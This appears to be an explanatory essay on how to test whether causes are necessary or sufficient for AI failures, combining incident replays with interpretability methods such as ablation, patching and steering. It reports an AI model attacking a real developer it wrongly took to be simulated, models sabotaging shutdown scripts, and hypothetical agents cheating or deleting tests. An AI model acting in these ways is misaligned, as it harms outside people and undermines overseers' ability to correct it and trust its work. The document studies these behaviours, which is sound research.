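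When a run grows too long for a model to take in, the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the developer's account was older than the exercise and that the developer was not an authorised target, and a warning of consequences for real people. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator made up the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They also asked separate copies of the model directly about the developer.

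With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but the attack rate did not change. With all 16, the model continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. This count includes preparing an attack, so the model may not have delivered malicious code each time. If the true rate were below about 89%, the chance of getting 25 out of 25 would be less than 5%.

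The replays refute the claim that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked this information. They are also evidence that it did not need to believe the developer was unreal, because it apparently went on attacking without that belief. This evidence is less direct, because one copy of the model answered the question about whether the developer was real and another carried out the attack, and the second copy may have reasoned its way back to the belief. When the researchers repeated their questions after every turn of the 25 fully clarified replays, Mythos 5 described the developer as simulated more and more often as the attack went on. In another experiment, they had it investigate the developer for several turns before answering, and it concluded in every run that the developer was simulated. So Mythos 5 may still have needed the belief at the moment it acted, even though telling it the truth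 beforehand made no difference.

The attack could also have produced the belief. The researchers had another Claude model, Opus 5, judge whether the results of Mythos 5's commands were evidence of a link between the developer and the exercise. Opus 5 judged that the results counted against a link in 18 of the 25 replays and supported it in one. Mythos 5 was growing more convinced even though the evidence mostly counted against a link. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning the model favours conclusions that let it carry on.

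They also compiled 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its owner must be an AI. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than the other models, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. This one-sidedness is not strong evidence by itself, because the developer was real and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easy to overlook. The comparison between models and the change over time are more convincing. If the researchers are right, anyone who collected transcripts of these attacks would find the same false belief in many of them and could easily mistake a by-product of the attack for its cause.

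Attacks became much rarer when the researchers kept the 16 clarifications and added a section ordering the model not to attack. Mythos 5 then attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. The absence of a direct order not to attack was therefore nearly, but not strictly, necessary for an attack in these circumstances.

### Before and after the attack begins

Anthropic also replayed the incident, and its results suggest why AISI's clarifications had so little effect. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives the figures for replays that began before the attack and for those that began during it.

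| Replays of Mythos 5 | Change | Replays with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the attack | None | 83% |
| Anthropic, before the attack | Observations about harm added to the model's reasoning | 13% |
| Anthropic, attack under way | None | 98% |
| Anthropic, attack under way | Information that the developers were real and the approach wrong | 95% |
| AISI, attack under way | 16 clarifications | 100% |
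| AISI, attack under way | 16 clarifications and an order not to attack | 12% |

AISI's replays started after Mythos 5 had created an account and posted a booby-trapped bug report on the developer's project. Anthropic also found that information had almost no effect at that stage, whereas earlier, observations about harm cut the attack rate from 83% to 13%. The failure to consider harm may therefore have been necessary for the attack in most replays from the beginning, but unnecessary an hour later in the same run. An investigator who replays an incident from one point learns only about the circumstances at that point.

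The two early figures are hard to generalize from because Anthropic's researchers placed the observations in the model's own earlier reasoning. A model may be more likely to follow a thought it appears to have had already than the same fact in a summary. The drop shows that the inserted text could prevent most attacks, but Mythos 5 might still have attacked if it had learned the same facts from a web page.

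### Why did newer models attack less?

Both organisations also replayed the incident with other models. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack at rates between 0% and 13%. In AISI's replays, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in 225 attempts, even though the summary it received described one in progress. The scenario was not enough to make every model attack, so something about the model also mattered, whatever the faulty premises and the frustrations of the task contributed.

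Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem went beyond one incident. In each, an agent had failed at a cybersecurity challenge and could turn to an outsider's software instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
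|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

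GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack in an easier scenario. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so some of its runs without an attack may just be unfinished. Ragin warned that cases without the outcome can be mixed in this way, and his advice to ask what happened instead works well here. All of these runs are still evidence that the scenarios aren't sufficient for an attack, but they are much less useful as evidence that a model is safe.

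Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer Claude models' improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, one designed to see whether it would behave well, in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Replacing one model with another changes the training, the abilities and the awareness of testing at once, so the comparison is far from Mill's method of difference. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change how strongly a single model suspects a test while keeping everything else about the model the same.

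### Grok's posts and resistance to shutdown

Investigators used simpler changes to a prompt in two cases from July 2025. That month, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. In a public apology, xAI traced the posts to an update, live for about 16 hours, that had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. Its engineers removed instructions in a series of tests and concluded that three were responsible. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human.

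If the offensive replies stopped when the engineers removed these lines, the lines were necessary in the circumstances of those replies. xAI did not publish how many replies it tested or how often they changed, so it is hard to judge how reliable the effect was. The lines were clearly not sufficient by themselves, since they were in place for every post that Grok answered under the update. xAI says they caused trouble in certain circumstances, such as when a thread already contained hateful posts that Grok then imitated.

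xAI also described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. Removing lines from one model's prompt can't support that. To test it, the engineers would have had to give the same prompt and the same threads to other models. If another model had replied politely, then something about Grok's model was also part of the cause, and deleting the lines would have removed one way of setting it off.

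The other case began with experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Models working through simple maths problems received a warning that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some disabled the shutdown script, which many readers took as a sign of self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had instructions to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, but nothing established which took priority.

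When the experiment was rerun with a prompt that explicitly gave the shutdown priority over the task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting. For those models in that setting, ambiguity about which instruction had priority was necessary for the resistance. This refutes the idea that a drive for self-preservation was strong enough to produce resistance whatever the instructions. The results are equally consistent with a weaker drive that yields to a clear order and with no drive at all.

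The finding didn't hold for every model and prompt. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade reported that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. The clarity and emphasis of the instructions affected how often this happened. Similarly, in the AISI replays, a direct order prevented most but not all of Mythos 5's attacks.

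### Starting with agents that behave well

In all these investigations, someone started with a failure and tried to make it go away. A researcher can also start with agents that behave well and try to make them fail. An invented experiment tests whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each of 200 agents built on one model sees a teammate finish a coding task honestly, then does a similar task itself, and 4 of the 200 cheat. Another 200 agents get the same tasks, but each sees its teammate cheat and receive full credit, and 180 of them cheat.

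Judging by the first group, only about 2% of the agents would have cheated anyway, so the bad example accounts for nearly all of the 90% in the second. The example was nearly sufficient for cheating in these circumstances, though 20 agents stayed honest despite it. It was not necessary, since 4 agents in the first group cheated without it. These results count as evidence only if the researcher defined "cheating" before seeing them.

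Such a result would apply to agents built on that model doing that kind of task. Another model might ignore the teammate, and the same model might refuse to copy a shortcut that harmed a real person. The researcher would have to repeat the experiment with other models and tasks to find out.

The experiment also wouldn't show which part of the example mattered, since the second group saw a teammate both cheat and get credit for it. A third group could see the same cheat rejected. If about 180 of those agents cheated too, seeing the cheat would be enough for it to spread, even without the credit. If only a handful did, the credit would be nearly necessary.

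## Does removing a component show that it is necessary?

Researchers can also experiment inside a model by ablating one component in a failing run and leaving everything else unchanged. This is Mill's method of difference, and it gives much better evidence than a collection of failing transcripts. But it only tests whether the component is necessary for the failure, and it can mislead even about that, because there are several ways to ablate a component and a model may have more than one way to produce the same output.

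### How to remove a component

A component's output is a list of numbers that later parts of the model use, so a researcher who removes the component has to put other numbers in their place. Zero ablation replaces them all with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) avoided this method in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of the early language model GPT-2 small, because zero is an arbitrary value. If one of these numbers normally varies between 48 and 52, later parts of the model may depend on its being near 50, and a zero could disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the information the component carries.

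Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues studied how the model chooses between two names in a sentence. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed the information about which name a component was outputting but kept the information that it was a name. The average can also be a value that never occurs naturally. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, cites the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, and whose average is the centre of that circle.

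Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. The replacement is a value the component really produces, but the result depends on which other input is used. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied a lot between prompts.

To remove a direction rather than a whole component, researchers use a formula:

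h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h is the list of activations and v is a vector of length one in the chosen direction. The product h·v measures how far the activations extend in that direction, and the formula subtracts that amount along v. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h·v is 3 and h′ is (0, 4).

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all these methods on one scale. It uses pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true. A component's normal activation on a statement is +1, its activation on the partner statement is −1, and the midpoint, which doesn't distinguish the two, is 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, so an activation of zero is at −2 on the scale. Setting this neuron to zero while the model processes the true statement therefore replaces its signal for "true" with a signal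 for "false" that is twice as strong as the one the false statement produces.

If a failure stops after such an ablation, the cause may be the opposite signal rather than the absence of the original one. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds under several kinds of ablation.

### What a removal adds to the fourfold table

Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head makes the coding agent delete tests, and removes the head in each of the 40 failing runs. In 38 of them, the agent no longer deletes tests.

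| | Failed | Did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Head working normally | 40 | Not examined |
| Head removed | 2 | 38 |

If the change isn't due to chance, the head was necessary in the circumstances of those 38 runs. (If a prompt leads to failure only half the time, one good rerun is weak evidence, but five in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.) The other two runs refute the claim that the head is always necessary.

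Removing the head is an improvement on analytic induction, because Cressey couldn't take away an embezzler's debt and replay the year to see whether he still stole. It gives the researcher 38 cases without the failure, each closely matched to a case with it, but the head is missing from all 38. To test whether the head is sufficient for the failure, the researcher needs runs in which the head was working and nothing went wrong. Those runs belong in the cell marked "not examined", and removing the head from more failing runs would not fill it.

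In this example the missing runs already exist. The head is part of the model, so it was also present in the 960 good runs, which shows that its presence is not sufficient for failure. A more interesting claim is that the agent fails whenever the head is strongly active. To test this, the researcher has to measure the head's activity in the good runs or make the head strongly active by patching or steering.

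### Two components

Removing one component at a time can lead to opposite mistakes, depending on how the components combine. In one simple system, the agent deletes a test only if components A and B are both working. A might signal a deadline, and B a failing test. In another system, either component alone is enough for the agent to delete the test.

| Components working | Does the agent fail if it takes both? | Does the agent fail if either is enough? |
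|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes |
| A only | No | Yes |
| B only | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

An ablation starts with components A and B both working and removes one. If the failure requires both, removing either stops it. One researcher may then conclude that A causes the failure and another that B does, when each component is necessary but not sufficient. If either is sufficient alone, removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests components one at a time will wrongly dismiss both.

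Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these arrangements AND gates and OR gates. They add a third, the ADDER gate, in which each component contributes separately to a total. They looked for all three in GPT-2 small by removing connections and, in the reverse experiment, restoring single connections in a run they had disrupted. They then removed one or two connections from each gate. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one in AND gates, but much more in ADDER gates. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect.

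The OR result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues classified a connection as part of an OR gate only if the removal experiment had missed it. Better evidence is that connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect if those components were interchangeable, while connections into an AND gate typically came from components with different functions.

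It isn't clear how common OR gates are. One search method found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, and another found far more ADDER connections. Mueller thinks the effects of components usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. In 2024 he knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components acted at once and each was enough to produce the same effect.

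He did know of cases where one component acts and another stands in for it when it is missing. He compares them to two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but her throw wasn't necessary, because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. If we removed Suzy's throw and checked only whether the bottle still broke, we would wrongly conclude that her rock hadn't broken it.

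### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found something like Billy's rock in GPT-2 small. They gave the model sentences about two people that stop just before a name. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a drink, so the missing name is "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, seemed to do most of the copying of the right name to the output. The researchers measured performance as the difference between the model's scores for the two names. When they removed all three name movers at once, this difference fell by only 5%.

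Wang and colleagues searched the altered model and found eight other heads that now contributed directly to the answer. These backup heads didn't normally move the right name to the output. The researchers suggested that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks that can work without them.

McGrath and colleagues showed that a language model can compensate for a removed layer even if it was trained without dropout. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these changes were strongest, they made up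 for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a layer that had added 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3. They therefore warned against concluding from a small ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a researcher can miss by removing only the name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing all three changed the difference between the two names' scores by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

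There are too many such combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 10,296 pairs and more than nine quadrillion groups of eleven, the number of name movers and backups together. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by removing a known group first, then measuring how much more each other head's removal matters than it did in the intact model. Ranking heads by this difference placed a backup above an ordinary head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best measure they took from the intact model and 50% for guessing.

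They also checked that the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers and not just to damage. From 5,000 random groups of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these groups instead of the name movers cut the success rate to about 40%, so damage alone did not trigger the backups.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the model is intact. Their solution depends on knowing what to remove first, which was easy here because Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers. Someone investigating a new failure may remove A, see no change and put it back before testing B. They would need another reason to suspect A, such as a large direct contribution to the output.

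### Do backups switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent self-repair often comes from components that counteract the main one all the time, rather than from "backup" components that do nothing until another one fails. When a researcher removes the main component, this opposition weakens or reverses, so the model seems to have repaired itself.

They tested the idea on four models that judged statements true or false, changing the signal from the main component in steps. A component that switches on in an emergency should contribute the same amount until the signal falls below some level, then suddenly contribute more. A component that is always opposed should change steadily, following the equation

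E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is its contribution to the right answer, λ is the position on their scale and "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main component. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. With an "own" value of 1 and a γ of −3, for example, it contributes −2 in the normal model, where λ is 1, and +1 when the main signal is neutral.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the main component could influence. Of these, 68 showed a reliable slope, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the sentences about names also fitted the equation, and all seven were counterweights. The fitted lines predicted most of the variation at intermediate steps they had left out of the fit, although a gentle curve might have predicted it equally well. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similarly gradual change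 in another model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads one by one, the backup response grew and the suppression by other heads fell almost to zero.

If removing component A leaves a failure in place, another component, B, may have been sufficient for the failure all along, as in an OR gate. But B may instead have worked against the failure while A was present, and begun to cause it only after A was removed. In both cases A was not necessary in the circumstances, but in the second case the intact model did not have two independent causes of the failure.

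### Removing a direction without removing the information

Researchers often choose which direction to remove by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from a model's activations. If a probe can predict whether a statement is true, the researchers project out the direction it uses and see whether the model gets worse. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe on the altered activations to test whether projecting out the direction removes the information.

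The new probe did as well as the old one in every case he tested. One small model had to track how deeply brackets were nested, and the probe's accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation. Another had to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and the probe's accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988.

Suppose a layer stores a fact y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Projecting out that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second number. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first copy, and doesn't change if they use the second. The layer still contains y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it. In the bracket task, removing one direction reduced models' accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the answer perfectly.

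If projecting out a direction stops a failure, the direction was necessary in those circumstances, but it doesn't follow that the failure depended on whatever the direction is named after. And if a model goes on lying after researchers remove its "deception" direction, it may still have information about deception elsewhere in the same layer. Jiang concludes that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. That is too strong, because ablation can show that the direction was necessary, even though it doesn't test whether the information was.

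To test whether the information is necessary, Jiang used a more thorough method from earlier research. He trained a probe, projected out its direction, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe could beat chance or he reached a limit. He then removed all those directions from the running model at once. Removing so many directions could harm the model regardless of what they encode, so he also tried removing the same number of random directions.

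The table gives his results on parity for two pretrained models, which he had adapted to the task. It expresses each loss as a fraction of the model's advantage over guessing, so a loss of 1 would mean the model did no better than guessing.

| Model | Loss after removing up to 256 probe directions | Loss after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.89 | 0.013 |

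A model that had scored 100% would score about 65% after a loss of 0.71 and about 56% after a loss of 0.89. Removing one direction from Pythia had lowered its average score by at most 3.6 percentage points at any layer, which would have suggested that the model hardly used the information.

In one run, however, Jiang removed 23 directions from a small Mamba model without making it worse at the parity task, even though a new probe's accuracy fell to 51.4%, about chance. The linearly readable information wasn't necessary there, but the model may have used the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

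These results come from small models doing simple tasks, and they varied widely between training runs. The erasure was also often incomplete. With the pretrained models, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs, so Jiang treats their performance losses as lower bounds. The random control becomes less useful when the researcher has to remove a large part of a layer. Removing 256 random directions from Pythia reduced its performance by 0.418 on the bracket task, which means that much of the damage there was unrelated to what the directions encoded.

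### When removal simply damages the model

Damage is an even bigger problem when the behaviour under study is a failure. Damaging a model that does arithmetic makes it perform worse, so researchers can see that something is wrong. But if they damage a coding agent that deletes tests, it may stop deleting them because it can no longer write code, so the change doesn't show that the removed component specifically caused the deletions.

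A researcher can guard against this by removing a random set of components of the same size and kind. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build this control into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after circuit removal) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

Suppose a model scores 90%, removing a circuit cuts the score to 10%, and removing a random set of components of the same size cuts it to 60%. The circuit's necessity is (60 − 10) ÷ 90, or about 0.56. If removing the random set had also cut the score to 10%, the circuit's necessity would be zero, even though removing it lowered the score by 80 percentage points.

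Li and Subramani applied this test to six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. Most circuits made up of attention heads and larger processing blocks passed. But removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much damage. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks, large layers that process each position in the text separately. Such blocks may well be necessary for addition, but only because they are necessary for nearly every task.

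The random control couldn't reveal this because it only removed components outside the circuit, leaving the shared blocks in place. When researchers study a failure, they therefore also need to check what else the ablation stops. If removing a head stops the agent from deleting tests but the agent still writes working code, the head has some special connection with the failure. There is much less reason to think so if the agent also stops writing working code.

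### Other inputs and other tasks

Li and Subramani also asked whether the same parts mattered from one example to the next. They compared circuits of large components with circuits of single neurons, using two methods to estimate which parts were important. Each cell below gives the results of both methods.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
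| Extra accuracy lost when researchers remove a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

The large components recur across examples but are hardly specific to the task, so an explanation of a failure based on them may fit every failing transcript and most of the good ones too. The neurons are much more specific, but few of them recur, so an explanation based on them may fit one transcript and not the next.

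The choice of method also greatly affected which components were included in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits shared, divided by the number of distinct components across both. When they used both methods on the same task, the circuits of large components overlapped by only 0.23 on average. When they used just one of the methods on two different tasks, the overlap was 0.56. Researchers should therefore call a circuit "the" circuit for a failure only if a different method also finds it.

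In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) held the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Five Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D", some other words and "A B C" again, the right answer is "D". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using words from four frequency bands and a mixture of them. Removing any one of these circuits left the model with at most one right answer in 225.

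All 75 circuits were therefore necessary by this test, yet they differed. In the largest model, two circuits that the researchers extracted from different samples of the same frequency band had an overlap of only about 0.39. Different circuits can all be necessary for the same behaviour partly because they share some connections. A set can also be necessary when some of its members are not. For example, if a failure requires both A and B, removing A together with an irrelevant component Z will stop it. If either A or B is enough to cause the failure, removing both will stop it, though neither was necessary alone.

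Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences between the circuits meant that the models use one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones. They took the connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band and added them to the connections that all the circuits shared. The additions improved performance on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, depending on the model. The small advantage for the original band remained under resample ablation, but it was no longer reliable under mean ablation and almost disappeared under zero ablation.

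So these connections were useful for copying words in general, whatever band they came from. The researchers also trained small models that did use two mechanisms, and the same analysis distinguished them, so it can detect specialisation. But their main evidence comes from one copying task, with a smaller study of grammar supporting the same conclusion.

An engineer who stops a failure by removing several hundred connections should be equally careful about claiming that each one is necessary. A natural next step is to put them back a few at a time. Suppose the failure returns when the engineer restores only connection A, and also when they restore only connection B. Either connection is then enough to bring the failure back with the rest of the model as it is, but removing just one of them from the intact model would not have stopped it.

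## What would show that a component is sufficient?

To test whether a component is sufficient, a researcher has to add it to runs without the failure, or make it more active in them. Suppose the researcher takes 100 of the coding agent's 960 good runs and makes the suspected attention head behave as it does when the agent deletes a test. If the agent now deletes a test in 70 of them, the head's activity was sufficient in the circumstances of those runs, apart from a few where the deletion may be due to chance. It was not sufficient in the other 30, so it is not always sufficient.

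Researchers can add the component through a form of activation patching, copying its activation from a failing run, or through steering, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction. They can also switch off the rest of the model and see whether the component produces the behaviour alone. This second test is much more demanding, because patching and steering leave the rest of the model active, where it can contribute to the behaviour.

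### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which components process the landmark.

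The result depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a place, so patching between them can't find the components that handle the language or the kind of answer. Similarly, if two prompts for the coding agent differ only in whether they mention a deadline, patching can find only components whose activity depends on the deadline.

In this literature, the "clean" run is the one in which the model shows the behaviour under study, and the "corrupted" run has a changed prompt and lacks the behaviour. When the behaviour is a failure, the failing run is the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run "denoising", which tests whether the activation is "sufficient to restore" the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run is resample ablation, which they call "noising", and it tests whether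 the original activation was "necessary to maintain" the behaviour.

The two directions may find different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the model affects the completion. The corrupted prompts are random English words.

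| Patched activation | Does noising it break the behaviour? | Does denoising it restore the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Nobel" | Yes | No |
| The word "Peace" | Yes | No |
| The attention head | Yes | No |
| The neuron | Yes | Yes |

Noising any of the four breaks the behaviour, because the neuron needs both words. Denoising the head brings "Nobel" to the second position, but the word already there is still random, such as "table", so the neuron doesn't respond. Denoising the neuron restores the behaviour because its saved activation already reflects both words. When either of two components is enough, denoising instead finds components that noising misses.

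The neuron passes the sufficiency test partly because it comes at the end of the chain, and almost any component that late would pass. In the extreme case, a researcher could copy the whole last layer from a failing run and reproduce that run's next word every time, without learning anything about why the model produced it. A researcher who finds a sufficient component should therefore also ask what activated it.

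A sufficient set can also be smaller than the full circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, a finer version of the technique that copies an activation along a single connection. In the Nobel circuit, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough, since the head then passes its output to the neuron without a separate patch. But if the researcher instead disrupts every connection except a chosen few, they must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron intact.

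### What the rest of the model supplies

"Sufficient to restore" is a weaker claim than "sufficient". Suppose a researcher copies a head's activation from a failing run of the coding agent into a good run, and the agent deletes a test. The good run already had a test that the code could not pass, permission to edit files, and a model capable of deleting them. The patch supplied only the last missing condition, as the short circuit did in Mackie's example of the house fire. In a run where the code passes every test, the same patch might do nothing. The researcher should try it on many kinds of good runs, not just near copies of the failing one.

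A failed patch can also be hard to interpret. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) examined how code-writing models produce the syntax of different programming languages. Patching worked in only 2 of 45 settings and steering in 9, mostly at strengths that damaged the output. One problem was that patching put an activation from halfway through a function in another language just after a label announcing Python code. This created a state that the network never produces by itself, and the model fell back on writing Python. The failure is weak evidence about what the same activation would do in a context that suits it.

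### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

As before, h is the model's activations and v is a direction of length one. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the push goes along v or against it. If h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and α is 2, then h′ is (5, 4). A common way to find v is to subtract the model's average activations in cases without the behaviour from its average activations in cases with it.

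Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, steered Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on prompts that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. On 42 of 100 prompts, the unsteered model "derailed", meaning it asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Asking a clarifying question is hardly misbehaviour, but the same experiment would work for a failure. Jalal-Kamali found the steering direction using 50 of the prompts and tested it on the other 50.

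| Strength of the push (α) | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the model derailed | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The paper's abstract describes this as driving the behaviour from 0% to 86%, but that compares a strong push forwards with a strong push backwards. A test of sufficiency should start from the unsteered model, which derailed on 20 of the 50 prompts. With the strongest push forwards, it derailed on 43. The p-value Jalal-Kamali reports for this change fits only if 23 prompts switched to derailing and none switched back. So the push was sufficient on 23 of the 30 prompts the model would otherwise have answered.

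The push was also very strong, using a vector about as long as the typical activation vector it changed. At half that strength, the model derailed on only ten more prompts than it did without steering. The responses remained fluent, and an equally strong push in the opposite direction eliminated derailing, so the effect was not just caused by disturbing the model. A push in a random direction would have been another useful check, but Jalal-Kamali reports random controls only for the ablation.

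For that test, Jalal-Kamali projected the direction out of all 80 layers, then swapped the two halves of the prompts and repeated the whole procedure.

| | First half tested | Second half tested |
|---|---|---|
| Derailed, intact model | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Derailed, direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Derailed, random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Removing the direction stopped the model from derailing on 14 of the 21 prompts in one test and 18 of the 23 in the other. (In the first test, the model also started derailing on two prompts it had previously answered.) The direction was therefore necessary in the circumstances of 32 of the 44 original cases. In the other 12, the model still derailed after the removal, perhaps by another route or because the estimate of the direction was imperfect.

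Adding the direction usually produces the behaviour and removing it usually stops it, so the two tests agree well here. Both effects have exceptions, however, so the direction is strictly neither sufficient nor necessary.

### A persona direction in several models

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran both kinds of test on emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow task. Their models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B family. After fine-tuning on code with undisclosed security flaws, some occasionally gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. They treat the resulting direction as a "persona" that the model can adopt.

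Drake and Eberstadt then added the direction to a second model, which shared only its original pretraining with the model the direction came from. That second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction of the same size. These figures average the results for directions from three training runs. They left out a fourth run because its model gave only one misaligned answer, too few to calculate a direction.

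The paper concludes that the persona is "causally sufficient". The comparison with random directions is good evidence that the direction has a specific effect, but more than 97% of the responses still didn't count as misaligned. This result refutes the claim in Robinson's sense of "sufficient", but supports the weaker claim that the direction makes misalignment more likely.

The effect also depended on which model the direction was added to. In the raw pretrained model, the direction raised the rate of misaligned answers on 20 new questions from 3.8% to 6.3%, while a random direction gave a rate of 3.4%. In the version already tuned to follow instructions, it produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts on the original questions. Steering could still misalign that version, since another persona direction, which the researchers had built from the instruction-tuned model itself, raised its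 rate to 11.5% when added at the same strength.

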